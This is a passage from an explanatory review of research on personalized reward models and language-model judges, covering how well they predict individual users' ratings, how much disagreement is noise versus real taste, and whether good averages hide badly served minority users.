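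The improvement was smaller on a second dataset of 584 conversations, which has one overall rating per conversation and no user profiles. The correlation there rose from 0.16 without memory to 0.24 with memory and calibration, and to 0.28 in a version that took more account of the type of task. Each rating covers several good and bad moments in a conversation, which may partly explain why the ratings are hard to predict.

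The benchmark, PersTurnBench, uses the memory judge in place of users to compare AI models. Each model writes a new response at 300 points in the old conversations, and the judge scores each response for the user in that conversation. Average scores for seven models ranged from 4.43 to 4.81. No user rated the new responses. Noisy scores can still give a reliable average, but only if the judge's errors don't favor particular AI models, as some reward models' errors do. Wang and colleagues recommend the benchmark for screening models before a study with users, not as a replacement for one.

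### Complaints about a personalized research tool

In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) studied a more specialized task than planning a trip or a gift. They built MyScholarQA, which answers research questions with a report citing scientific papers. It writes a profile of a researcher from papers the researcher has picked. When the researcher asks a question, it proposes ways to tailor the answer, called actions, and then writes the report.

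Twenty-one computer scientists used the tool in paid 90-minute interviews. They brought five papers and three questions of their own and thought aloud as they worked. They judged statements in their profiles, proposed actions, and how well the reports carried out those actions. Of their 1,044 judgments, 73% were positive. One of the study's researchers read all the judgments and grouped the reasons for dissatisfaction. The nine most common are listed below.

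| Output | Complaint | Share of complaints about that output |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Uses terms or details that don't fit the person's field | 27.6% |
| Profile | Presents something true of some papers as true of the person in general | 17.9% |
| Profile | Presents a convention of the field as a personal trait | 12.8% |
| Profile | Draws a contrast that misdescribes the person | 12.2% |
| Action | Is so specific that it would limit what the report covers | 43.8% |
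| Action | Strays from the question | 23.6% |
| Report | Is too vague to be informative | 38.0% |
| Report | Has the wrong style or format | 25.3% |
| Report | Ignores part of the action | 22.8% |

Before the interviews, Balepur and colleagues tested the tool on simulated users, with a language-model judge checking, for example, whether the cited papers supported a statement in the profile. After some revisions to the prompts, the judge agreed with one of the researchers 82% to 97% of the time on most of these checks. The tool did well, but according to Balepur and colleagues the checks missed all nine problems. A judge can apply a definition accurately and still fail to predict what a user will object to. Some objections would be hard to predict from the text. For instance, users rejected certain actions because they doubted that the tool could carry them out.

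The researchers then tested whether judges could have predicted the complaints. For each output that a person had disliked, they added two that the same person had liked, one chosen at random and one as close as possible in style to the disliked output. Always answering "liked" would therefore be right 67% of the time. Four judges saw the same papers, actions and highlighted passages as the user, along with six worked examples and a definition of the quality in question. None did significantly better than 67% on any of the nine complaints. Giving the judges fewer examples, or asking only whether the user would be satisfied, didn't help.

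The judges did poorly, but the test was demanding and small. The percentages in the table imply 18 to 43 disliked outputs per complaint, or roughly 54 to 129 test cases. With 54 cases, a judge would need to get close to 80% right for us to be confident that it was better than the constant guess, and testing many judges and complaints at once raises the required accuracy further.

Accuracy also does not always reflect some of the useful information in a judge's ratings. If users liked two thirds of the outputs, a judge that flagged 60% of the disliked outputs and 30% of the liked ones would be right two thirds of the time, the same as always answering "liked". Its flags would still be better than chance, but hardly reliable enough to replace asking users.

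All the participants were computer scientists using one tool, so people in other fields or using other tools may have different complaints. Balepur and colleagues also acknowledge that another prompt or judge might do better, and suggest that reward models trained on more data from users could succeed where prompted judges failed.

### Judges compared with models trained on ratings

Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) made a comparison of this kind in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, though using models much simpler than a reward model. They collected ratings from people who used OpenHands, an AI agent that writes and edits software, in their everyday work. Each time the agent finished a task, the chat window showed a prompt to rate the work from one to five stars. This setting is closer to ordinary use than the interviews or the planning tasks, because people brought real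 problems of their own.

Users gave the 1,747 rated sessions an average of 4.07 stars. Three judges, built on o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4, read the full record of each session and predicted its rating. Their predictions had correlations of 0.22, 0.14 and 0.23, respectively, with the users' ratings. Three statistical models trained on the ratings reached 0.24, 0.27 and 0.29. These models used 15 features of each session rather than the full record, including the kind of task, signs that the agent had misunderstood, and whether it had sent finished code to the project's repository.

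The judges' scores were also too low. They differed from the user's rating by 1.7 to 2.1 stars on average, compared with about one star for the trained models, and o3 rarely gave five stars. Raising all of a judge's scores by a fixed amount could reduce this error but wouldn't change the correlation, so the low scores aren't the only problem.

Training on ratings therefore helped, but not dramatically. One of the two most useful features was the sentiment of the user's messages, many of which came after the agent had done some work. A message such as "this still doesn't run" largely reveals the rating the user will give. A reward model that scores a response before the user sees it would not have that reaction as input. The judges were given the same messages, which makes their low correlations more striking.

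Users rated only about 5% of sessions, and rated sessions contained more user messages than unrated ones, so the results describe people who are more inclined to engage. Because few users rated more than one session, there is almost no way to learn an individual's rating habits, which seem to have mattered a lot in the planning conversations.

### Do human outsiders guess better?

Language-model judges would look less deficient if people did no better at the task. In the dialogue studies by Numaya and colleagues and by Svikhnushina and Pu, ratings from people outside the conversation correlated with the participants' own at 0.14 to 0.35. Judges' correlations are in much the same range, though the chatbots, questions and rating scales all differed.

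In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) compared how well crowd workers and GPT-4 could guess 300 answers to two-option questions from a US opinion survey. Both saw a profile of the person who had answered, with facts such as age, education, religion, income and political party. Single crowd workers were right 59.6% of the time, a majority vote of three workers 63.3%, and GPT-4 62.3%.

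The result suggests that a better guesser wouldn't have helped much, because the profiles contained too little information. Dong and colleagues give the example of a doctor, since knowing someone's profession tells you almost nothing about what they like to drink. When GPT-4 rated its own confidence above a set level, it was right 79% of the time, compared with 71% for equally confident people, but each figure comes from fewer than 50 cases. The task was less like rating a chatbot than those in the dialogue studies, since nobody saw a conversation and the answers were political and social opinions. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer judges may do better.

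More recent comparisons use newer models but leave out the users' own opinions. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) took facts about people from their real chatbot conversations and had language models write responses tailored to them. Three annotators rated whether each tailored response was better than a generic one. Their ratings correlated with one another at only 0.33. The correlation with the annotators' ratings was about 0.37 for the best language-model judge and about 0.3 for reward models trained on those ratings.

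Judges also gave the tailored responses higher scores than the annotators did. Several judges gave higher scores to responses that openly mentioned a fact about the person, with phrases such as "Given your interest in machine learning", but such mentions made almost no difference to the annotators. Zhang and colleagues write that, ideally, the person a response is meant for should judge it.

Outsiders disagreed even more in *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026). Two annotators per pair guessed which of two conversations a user would find more satisfying, or answered "about the same". They gave the same answer 47% of the time. Two language-model judges agreed with the annotators more often, 59% of the time on average. Much of the remaining disagreement between judges and annotators came from ties, because annotators called 22% of the pairs a tie and the judges called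 hardly any.

Judges agree closely with outside annotators on some material. *GAUGE* (2026) had three annotators rate satisfaction in 150 customer-service conversations between AI agents and simulated customers. Judges built on Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had correlations of 0.85 and 0.83 with the annotators' ratings, about as high as the annotators' agreement with one another. These correlations are roughly four times as high as those between judges' ratings and real users' ratings of their own coding sessions. The conversations and models differ too much for an exact comparison, but a developer who checks a judge only against annotators could greatly overestimate how well it predicts users' satisfaction.

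## How much of the prediction error is inconsistency and how much is real difference between people?

A reward model that predicts 65% of users' choices could be doing badly or nearly as well as it can, depending on two limits. The first is the best score a model can get if it treats everyone alike, which is low when people want different things or choose inconsistently. The second is the noise ceiling, which also limits personalized models and is low only when people choose inconsistently.

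### A worked example

Suppose many users compare the same two responses. 75% of them really prefer A, the rest really prefer B, and each vote matches the voter's real preference 90% of the time. A's share of the votes is then:

0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.70

A non-personalized model has to favor the same response for everyone, so it does best by favoring A, which matches 70% of the votes. A perfect personalized model favors the response each user prefers and matches 90%. Of the best non-personalized model's 30 points of error, 20 come from real differences between people and 10 from noise. If a model scored 65% on a large set of pairs like this one, the other five points of error would come from favoring the less popular response on one pair in eight.

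A person asked the same question twice would give the same answer 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). This is lower than the 90% ceiling on prediction accuracy because either answer can be a slip, while a perfect predictor makes no slips.

Very different populations can produce the same votes:

| Real preferences and votes | Votes for A | Two people agree | One person agrees with their own earlier vote | Best non-personalized model | Noise ceiling |
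|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers A, and 70% of votes match | 70% | 58% | 58% | 70% | 70% |
| 75% prefer A, and 90% of votes match | 70% | 58% | 82% | 70% | 90% |
| 70% prefer A, and all votes match | 70% | 58% | 100% | 70% | 100% |

Information about the user could remove all the error in the bottom row but none of it in the top row. To tell the rows apart, researchers would have to ask the same people again or find that a person's choices on other pairs follow a pattern. Collecting one vote each from more people wouldn't help.

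Some researchers nevertheless calculate a ceiling from agreement between different people. *TripScore* (2025), a paper on AI travel planning, uses annotators who agreed with one another 71.7% of the time on a three-way choice. It assumes that there is one right answer and that every disagreement is an error, which gives a ceiling of 83.9%. The same method would turn the 58% agreement in the worked example into a ceiling of 70%, although the real ceiling is 90%. *TripScore* checks its formula by predicting how often all three annotators agree, and the prediction is close, but stable differences in taste could produce the same figure.

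Arena votes give a rough upper limit on the error from inconsistency and differences between people combined, even without repeat votes. An experimental Skywork model matched 79.8% of the Arena votes in Preference Proxy Evaluations without knowing who was voting. Unless it had seen some of those votes in training, the two sources account for at most about 20 points of a non-personalized model's error on them. If a model matches only 65% of the votes, at least about 15 of its 35 points of error must then come from misjudging what most voters prefer.

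### Asking the same person twice

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measures inconsistency most directly, but in a small sample. Paid participants supplied questions from their own ChatGPT history and compared two new responses to each. The same AI model wrote both responses, one with facts about the person and one without. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier answers, and they preferred the same response 68% of the time. They were more consistent when they had first called a response "much better" (34 of 46) than "slightly better" (17 of 29).

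If every vote were equally likely to be a slip, 68% agreement would imply a noise ceiling of 80%, since 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. But if people are certain about some pairs and choose at random on the others, the ceiling would be only 68%. The true ceiling could be anywhere between the two. With 75 comparisons, the 68% figure is uncertain by about ten points either way, and probably by more because only ten people took part. The count also appears to treat a change to "about the same" as a disagreement, which would make people look less consistent than they are when choosing between two responses.

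On pairs with a clear preference, the reward model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* scored 72.8%, which the paper describes as approaching the repeat rate of 73.9% for such pairs. By the reasoning above, though, that repeat rate allows a ceiling of up to 85%, so the model may have as much as 12 points left to gain. An existing Skywork reward model scored 58.8% on the same test, 15 points below even the lowest ceiling consistent with the repeat rate, so inconsistency can't explain all of its error. Personal differences don't explain all the rest either, because a version of the new model that used only general features, such as length, headings and quality, scored 67% on people it had not been trained on.

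*PRISM-X* provides a larger but less direct check. PRISM participants who returned after two years talked to four AI models side by side, then rated each conversation and ranked all four. Across 1,855 trials by 497 people, the ratings and the ranking agreed on the order of about 78% of pairs and on the favorite 68.8% of the time. GPT-4o, given each person's profile and the same transcripts, ordered only about 61% of pairs as the person had and picked their favorite 40% of the time.

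The gap between the judge and people's own consistency is wide, but the 78% isn't a noise ceiling. The participants answered both questions in one sitting, so remembering their ratings could have made their rankings more consistent. Switching from rating to ranking could also have made them less consistent. No one has yet measured the ceiling for repeated votes by Arena visitors or for choices between the same two responses in PRISM.

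How consistently people answer depends on the question. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) reports on 200 people who answered the same questions two weeks apart. They gave the same answer 80% of the time on items from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey, but 58% of the time on personality items and 53% in economic games. But when the personality answers were combined into scores for broad traits, scores from the two sessions had a correlation of 0.88. Combining noisy answers can thus give a stable description of a person, which is a reason to collect many choices before judging what a user likes.

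### Ratings without a settled preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should check whether labels express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, or formed an opinion on the spot from whatever came to mind. But they expect preferences to be stable when one response is clearly better.

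Ghafouri and colleagues draw part of their evidence from PRISM, where some participants happened to rate nearly identical exchanges more than once. In 136 of 683 such cases (20%), the two ratings were at least 15 points apart on the 100-point scale. One participant said "Hello", got the same routine greeting three times, and rated it 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 and later 54. The researchers suggest that this person saw the answer as balanced the first time and evasive the second.

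They then sorted 44 cases in which the request, response and AI model were the same. They attributed 25 to the person having no real preference and 14 to the person forming a preference on the spot. All 44 were chosen because the ratings differed by 15 points or more, so these figures don't mean that over half of PRISM's ratings reflect no real preference.

It is also hard to tell from unstable ratings how unstable people's choices are. Because PRISM hid the numbers, a participant who felt the same twice could still give different ratings, and a bad mood could lower the ratings of two responses without changing the choice between them. People's general wishes seem steadier than their individual ratings. When *PRISM-X* showed participants what they had written two years earlier about how AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences, though seeing their own words may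 have encouraged them to agree.

Inconsistency doesn't necessarily cancel out when many labels are averaged. In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were. The less consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, and removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. One possible reason for the gap in ratings is that an annotator who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. If so, removing inconsistent annotators could also remove people with moderate views.

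Some apparent noise may come from context that nobody recorded. For example, a user may want a two-line answer on a phone and a full explanation at a desk. This user would look inconsistent if they compared the same responses in both places, but a model given that context could predict both choices. The noise ceiling therefore depends on what information the model has, as well as on how carefully people vote.

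### Separating careless voters from attentive ones

Users who vote on their own conversations know what they wanted, but nobody checks whether they read both responses. In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) propose a way to estimate each voter's attentiveness without asking anyone to vote twice. The service generates one response with a stronger model and the other with a weaker one. Attentive voters should pick the stronger model's response more often, while those who click at random will pick each about half the time.

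Their formula for a voter's chance of choosing the stronger model is:

P(stronger) = 0.5 + attentiveness × (μ − 0.5)

Attentiveness runs from 0 to 1, and μ is the share of comparisons in which fully attentive voters pick the stronger model. If μ is 0.8, a voter with an attentiveness of 1 picks the stronger model 80% of the time, and a voter with an attentiveness of 0 picks it 50% of the time. A voter who picks it 65% of the time has an estimated attentiveness of about 0.5.

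An algorithm starts with a guess about how attentiveness varies across voters. It uses that guess and each person's votes to estimate how attentive they are, then revises the guess to fit these estimates. It repeats the two steps until the results stop changing. The developer can then train on votes from, say, the most attentive 80% of voters.

Cai and Li tested this only on simulated voters, typically 400 with 50 votes each. Attentive choices came from a Skywork reward model, and careless ones were random. With a μ of 0.74, an assistant trained on all the votes beat the original assistant in 60% of comparisons. Filtering raised this to 64%, and filtering by the voters' true attentiveness would have given 67%. When both responses came from the same AI model, filtering made no difference, because there was no stronger model for attentive voters to favor.

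Unlike real voters, the simulated attentive voters all had the same taste, and Cai and Li assume in their main analysis that μ is known and equal for everyone. Suppose the stronger model usually writes longer answers, and a careful reader who likes short ones picks its answers only half the time. The formula gives this reader an attentiveness of 0, so a developer who filters by attentiveness would discard their votes as careless. Filtering could therefore remove some of the real differences that a personalized model needs to learn. When μ varies, Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking their prompts into account, but two people with similar prompts can still have different tastes.

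The method also needs far more votes per person than Arena has. With three votes and a μ of 0.8, a fully attentive voter would have only a 51% chance of picking the stronger model all three times, and a careless voter would have a 12.5% chance. A single vote for the weaker model is therefore weak evidence that the voter wasn't paying attention.

### Disagreements that have reasons

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines what annotators disagree about, using the individual labels behind two public datasets, MultiPref (four annotators per pair) and HelpSteer2 (three to five). It counts a pair as contested if annotators preferred different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were contested.

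The researchers read samples of contested pairs and recorded the likely causes, often more than one per pair.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Different ways of refusing a request | 20% | 0% |
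| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements between annotators reflect individual preferences rather than mistakes. In one example, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response was 356 words long and the other was 53, and sensible people could prefer either.

Their evidence makes this plausible but doesn't prove it. The researchers inferred the causes from the text, and agreed only moderately on which ones applied. More importantly, even if the text shows a reason for annotators to disagree, each annotator might not choose the same way again. Someone with no strong feeling about length might pick the long answer today and the short one tomorrow.

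Whatever makes annotators disagree about a pair of responses, a reward model should ideally give the two similar scores. Zhang and colleagues tested this by measuring, in effect, the chance that a contested pair has a smaller score gap than a pair on which annotators agreed. Guessing would give 0.5, and standard reward models got between 0.40 and 0.49, so their gaps on contested pairs were no smaller and sometimes tended to be larger. Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority's didn't fix this. On MultiPref, a language-model judge named a winner about as often in contested pairs (73.8%) as in agreed ones (73.1%).

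The researchers did better with a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response instead of a single number, reaching 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. However, it predicted annotators' preferences almost exactly as accurately as a standard model (66.4% compared with 66.3% on MultiPref). A developer who knows that people disagree about a pair can avoid training an assistant too hard towards one side, but still doesn't know which side a particular user is on.

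### How well other people's labels predict one person's

PERSONAJUDGE can be used to compare a group's answer with a model's prediction for one person. Three annotators labeled each of its 1,400 pairs, and they could also answer "neutral". He et al. then gave language models up to eight of an annotator's earlier judgments, sometimes with the annotator's spoken explanations, and asked the models to predict that annotator's other labels.

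On pairs where at least two annotators agreed, the majority label matched an individual annotator's label 79.8% of the time for harmlessness and 76.7% for helpfulness. The language models averaged 49.0% and 52.7% respectively across 64 combinations of model and examples. On these figures, the majority label appears to predict individuals' labels far better than a model given their past judgments.

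Most of that advantage comes from counting the annotator's own vote in the majority. If all three annotators had picked labels at random, the majority would still have matched about 71% of the labels on such pairs. The researchers' figures imply that a randomly chosen label from one of the other two annotators would match about 60% of the time for harmlessness and 53% for helpfulness. The models were therefore about 11 points less accurate than another annotator's label on harmlessness and roughly as accurate on helpfulness. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of preferences about AI-generated graphic designs, has a similar problem. It gives 74.1% as a limit for models trained on its five raters' votes, but it calculates that limit from the share of raters in the majority on each pair, which would average 69% even if the raters chose at random.

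PERSONAJUDGE also contains evidence that some of the disagreement reflects real differences between annotators. The models predicted an annotator's judgments better from that annotator's past judgments than from another annotator's, by 2.8 points for harmlessness and 4.4 for helpfulness. If disagreement were only noise, it wouldn't matter whose examples the models saw. The advantage was largest with four or eight examples.

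The effect is modest, and part of it may reflect how readily each annotator chooses "neutral". Always predicting each annotator's most common label scored 50.2% for harmlessness, slightly better than the models, and 46.4% for helpfulness. Knowing how often someone chooses "neutral" would not help to predict an Arena vote once ties are excluded. The annotators were also professionals judging other people's conversations. The study can't show how much of the remaining error a better model could remove, because He and colleagues didn't ask the annotators to repeat any judgments.

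## Can a good average hide users for whom the model is usually wrong?

A reward model can be right about 80% of all choices and still be wrong about most of some users' choices. Researchers have produced such gaps with simulated users, whose tastes they control. Studies of real users have found no sign of a large group with opposite tastes, but most people have recorded so few choices that it is hard to tell whether the model is usually wrong about a user or missed those few choices by chance.

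### How one score settles a disagreement

When people disagree about two responses, a non-personalized model can match only some of them. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that a Bradley-Terry model settles such disagreements by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each response by the average rate at which people prefer it to each of the others.

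Suppose a request has three possible responses, and 60% of users rank them A, B, C from best to worst, while 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Response | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The fitted order is B, A, C, although most users prefer A to B. B comes first because Borda count favors responses that nearly everyone finds acceptable, and nobody ranks B last. The larger group disagrees with this order only about A and B, and the smaller group only about A and C, so per-user accuracy is two out of three pairs, or 67%, for everyone.

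The order A, B, C has a higher average accuracy, 73%, because it is right on all three pairs for 60% of users and on one of the three for the other 40%. A developer who compared the two orders by average pairwise accuracy would choose A, B, C, even though it is wrong on two of the three pairs for the smaller group.

Developers often reduce several people's labels to a majority vote before training, and this can lead to the same result. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this replaces Borda count with a voting rule that ranks responses by how many head-to-head majorities they win. Response A wins two, B wins one and C wins none, so the model learns the order A, B, C.

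The Borda result holds because training adjusts the scores until each response's average predicted win rate equals its actual average win rate, which is its Borda count. A response with a higher score always has a higher predicted win rate, so the scores and the Borda counts are in the same order. In the example, the fitted scores are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. These imply that 42% of users prefer A to B and 78% prefer A to C. The true share is 60% in each case, so both predictions are wrong even though their average is correct.

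The theorem assumes unlimited data, an equal chance of comparing any two responses, and that training can set each response's score separately and freely. Real reward models are often trained on a single pair per request and generalize from one request to others, so they follow Borda count only roughly. The result also depends on which responses people compare. If nobody had compared C with anything, the model would have ranked A above B. Halpern and colleagues warn that adding near-copies of a response can also change the scores, and language models produce many near-copies.

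Pairwise accuracy also counts every error equally, however much it matters to the user. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions assistant trained on feedback from mostly high-income students. Most of them prefer to read about things other than the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. This makes the answers slightly better for most students, but a few lose information they need to afford college.

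### Simulated users with rare tastes

In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested reward models on two sets of simulated users to see how large such gaps can get. One set comes from *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 10,402 open-ended prompts with eight responses each. Ten existing reward models score every response. Each simulated user is a set of ten weights, one for each reward model, and the user's score for a response is the weighted sum of the ten scores.

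Zollo and colleagues also tried a more common method, describing a persona to a reward model and having it score responses for that persona. The personas agreed too much, with one response winning a majority of their votes on close to 90% of prompts, compared with about half for the weighted users.

Zhao and colleagues simulated 100 of these weighted users, each with 20 training pairs and 20 test pairs. Each pair contained the user's favorite and least favorite of the eight responses. They then calculated how often the other users would have made the same choices as each user, and called the 15 users with the least agreement the minority.

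In the other dataset, DSP, each of 500 users always prefers one style of response. Academic style is the favorite of 60% of users and business style of 25%. The remaining users form three minority groups of 5% each, one preferring a literary style, one an entertainment style and one ordinary answers. Every pair compares a response in the user's favorite style with one in a randomly chosen other style.

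| Model | PersonalLLM: all | Majority | Minority | DSP: all | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Bradley-Terry | 83% | 88% | 57% | 72% | 79% | 31% |
| VPL (personalized) | 81% | 87% | 50% | 70% | 77% | 31% |
| GPO (personalized) | 81% | 89% | 34% | 72% | 78% | 34% |
| P-RLHF (personalized) | 86% | 89% | 70% | 77% | 78% | 70% |
| P-RLHF with extra weight on minority users | 88% | 90% | 73% | 76% | 76% | 73% |
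| PAFO (personalized) | 89% | 91% | 75% | 78% | 79% | 74% |

The standard model's 31% on DSP is well below chance, but it is about what a model can achieve with one score per response. A model that ranked styles purely by popularity would be wrong for a minority user whenever the other response was academic or business, which is half of the time. In the other half, both styles would be rare and the model would have to guess, so it would be right on 25% of pairs overall.

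VPL and GPO both learn a summary of each user's tastes, but for minority users they did about as badly as the standard model on DSP and worse than it on PersonalLLM. A model given information about users can therefore still predict unusual users' choices poorly. Zhao and colleagues suggest that common preferences dominate training because more of the data reflect them.

PAFO tries to prevent this in three steps:

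1. Train a personalized model on everyone's choices. This model predicts the majority well.
2. Make a copy for each minority group and train it further on that group's choices alone. On PersonalLLM, this specialist reached 87% for the minority but fell to 74% for the majority.
3. Train a single final model on everyone. For each pair, it learns both from the user's choice and from the probability that the model for that user's group assigns to it.

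The final model takes a learned representation of the user and some of their past choices as input, and does not need a group label. PAFO builds on a personalized model called P-RLHF. Compared with that model, it raised accuracy for minority users by about five points on both datasets without lowering accuracy for majority users.

P-RLHF had already achieved most of the improvement over the standard model. Giving minority users' choices up to 30% more weight in training also came within two points of PAFO's minority accuracy, although it lowered majority accuracy by two points on DSP. On PersonalLLM, where the minority has only 300 test pairs, the gap in accuracy between that method and PAFO amounts to five pairs.

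These gaps come from simulated users, so they don't estimate what happens to real people. Zhao and colleagues set the weights so that nearly every PersonalLLM user follows just one of the ten reward models, which means the 15 minority users out of 100 probably follow only one or two reward models between them. The users never contradict themselves, so inconsistent choices don't limit accuracy to below 100%. On DSP, a single taste decides every choice, so minority users share no other preferences with the majority that could raise the accuracy for them. Zollo and colleagues don't claim that their simulated users closely resemble people.

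Real tastes are probably more mixed. Using about 115,000 Arena votes, *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* estimates that a voter with average tastes picks a response with a table over an otherwise identical one 54% of the time. But it estimates that 42% of users prefer the response without the table. It also estimates that 46% of users dislike emojis, although the average effect of an emoji is slightly positive.

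A model that matches average preferences would be wrong about many people on each of these features. But people who dislike tables may like emojis, in which case the model's errors would be spread more evenly across users than in the simulations. The estimates also can't show whether the same people dislike tables every time, because the analysis treats each vote as if it came from a different person.

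### P-GenRM's check on PRISM

In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) looked for neglected groups among real users. P-GenRM is a personalized reward model that writes a description of what the user seems to want before it scores the responses. They sorted the descriptions for PRISM into 50 clusters by similarity and measured accuracy in each. Average accuracy was 65.2% when each cluster counted equally and 65.3% over all pairs. The researchers conclude that the model doesn't favor the most common kinds of user.

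The two averages can differ only if accuracy varies with cluster size. If the model were right 50% of the time in half of the clusters and 80% in the other half, and accuracy were unrelated to cluster size, both averages would be about 65%.

The results for individual clusters rule out a split that wide. Accuracy ranged from 58% to 75%, with a standard deviation of 4.0 points. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 4.7 points in clusters of 105 pairs, the median size. P-GenRM may therefore predict all the clusters equally well.

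Badly predicted users could still be scattered among the clusters. The clusters consist of P-GenRM's own descriptions, so if its description of someone's tastes is wrong, that person's choices are grouped with those of people with different tastes. The descriptions also change with the request, so one person's choices can fall into several clusters. A user for whom the model was nearly always wrong might lower each cluster's accuracy only slightly.

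The same check gave a different result for a non-personalized model, a fine-tuned Bradley-Terry model with 70 billion parameters. It scored 63.4% over all pairs but 60.6% when Zhang and colleagues averaged its accuracy over clusters. It apparently did worse on the smaller clusters, which would be expected if it had mostly learned common preferences. This 2.8-point gap is far smaller than the 31- and 47-point gaps between majority and minority users in the simulations, but averaging over clusters would also hide much of any gap between individuals.

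### How many choices does it take to judge one user?

The obvious alternative is to skip the clusters and calculate accuracy for each person. The difficulty is the small number of choices. If a model's true accuracy for a user is p and the user has n independent test pairs, the standard error of the measured accuracy is:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

PersonalRewardBench, by Ryan and colleagues, has a median of 22 pairs per user from PRISM and 7 from Arena. If a model's true accuracy for a user is 65%, an estimate from 22 pairs has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. If it is 70%, an estimate from 7 pairs has a standard error of about 17 points. The benchmark tests on only the last 30% of each user's conversations, which leaves roughly seven pairs for the typical PRISM user and two for the typical Arena user. The uncertainty on PRISM is larger than these calculations suggest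 because several pairs often come from the same message.

Chance alone would make a model appear to predict many users poorly, even if it were equally accurate for all of them. If its true accuracy were 65% for every PRISM user, about one in nine would still have a measured accuracy of 50% or less on 22 pairs. If its true accuracy were 70% for every Arena user, it would get most of the seven choices wrong for about one user in eight. In either case, a developer's list of the worst-predicted users would reflect only chance.

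*Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) shows how easily noise can be mistaken for differences in preference. It ranks AI models separately for each of 115 active Arena users and compares these rankings with the overall one. With the Bradley-Terry formula, the average correlation was only 0.04, which the paper takes as strong evidence that many users have fundamentally different preferences. But rankings based on too few votes would also have correlations near zero, and 57% of the users' rankings were statistically indistinguishable from a random order. With Elo, another rating formula, the average correlation was 0.43. The choice of formula shouldn't matter that much if the votes clearly determined each user's ranking.

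### Separating real differences from chance

Researchers can estimate how much accuracy really varies across users even when they can't measure it well for any one of them. The calculation uses the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation:

variance of true accuracy = variance of measured accuracy − average variance due to chance

Suppose a model is right 68.3% of the time for 90% of users and 35% of the time for the other 10%. Its average accuracy is 65%. If we measured each user's accuracy on 22 pairs, the results would have a standard deviation of about 14 points across users, compared with about 10 if every user had a true accuracy of 65%. PersonalRewardBench has 723 PRISM users, which is more than enough to detect that difference if the calculation accounts for related pairs.

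It would still be hard to say which users belonged to the badly predicted group. A user for whom the model got 10 of 22 choices right would be slightly more likely than not to belong to the well-predicted 90%, because that group is so much larger. A developer would need to test the model on more of that user's conversations to find out whether the low score was due to chance.

Published estimates of this kind for real users' choices are hard to find. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, comes closest, but with ratings instead of choices. For each of 1,394 PRISM participants, Raj fits a line that predicts the person's ratings from a reward model's scores:

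rating = slope × model's score + offset

A positive slope means that the person tends to give higher ratings to responses with higher scores. A negative slope means that the model tends to get their preferences backwards. Raj estimates the real variance of the slopes by subtracting the part due to chance, as above, and then moves each person's slope towards the average. The weight on the person's own slope is:

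weight = real variance / (real variance + chance variance of this person's slope)

If the two variances are equal, the slope moves halfway to the average. After this adjustment, only one of the 1,394 participants had a negative slope.

That is some evidence against a large group of PRISM participants whose preferences the model gets backwards, but it has three weaknesses. Because the average slope is positive, the adjustment can turn a negative slope positive when a person has few ratings. The reward model was also trained on choices from 1,113 PRISM participants, so it may fit them better than it would fit new users. Finally, if a person's slope is only slightly above zero, the model could predict their choices barely better than guessing.

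The personal lines reduced the typical error in predicted ratings from 25.5 to 23.3 points on PRISM's 100-point scale. Most of the reduction came from the offsets, which reflect how generously people rate. Pairwise accuracy stayed at 68.3%, because a different offset or positive slope doesn't change which of two responses scores higher.

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, used people's choices to look for users who consistently want the opposite of what most people want. They trained a model whose score has a part shared by all users and a personal part, which can outweigh the shared part and reverse a prediction. If such users exist, the personal part should help predict their held-out choices.

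Scores fitted to a user predicted that user's choices no better than scores fitted to somebody else, both for 1,029 PRISM participants and for 200 people from Community Alignment, a preference dataset with participants from five countries. On Community Alignment, removing the personal part of the scores changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. The personal part didn't help even for the 141 people with at least 200 pairs each.

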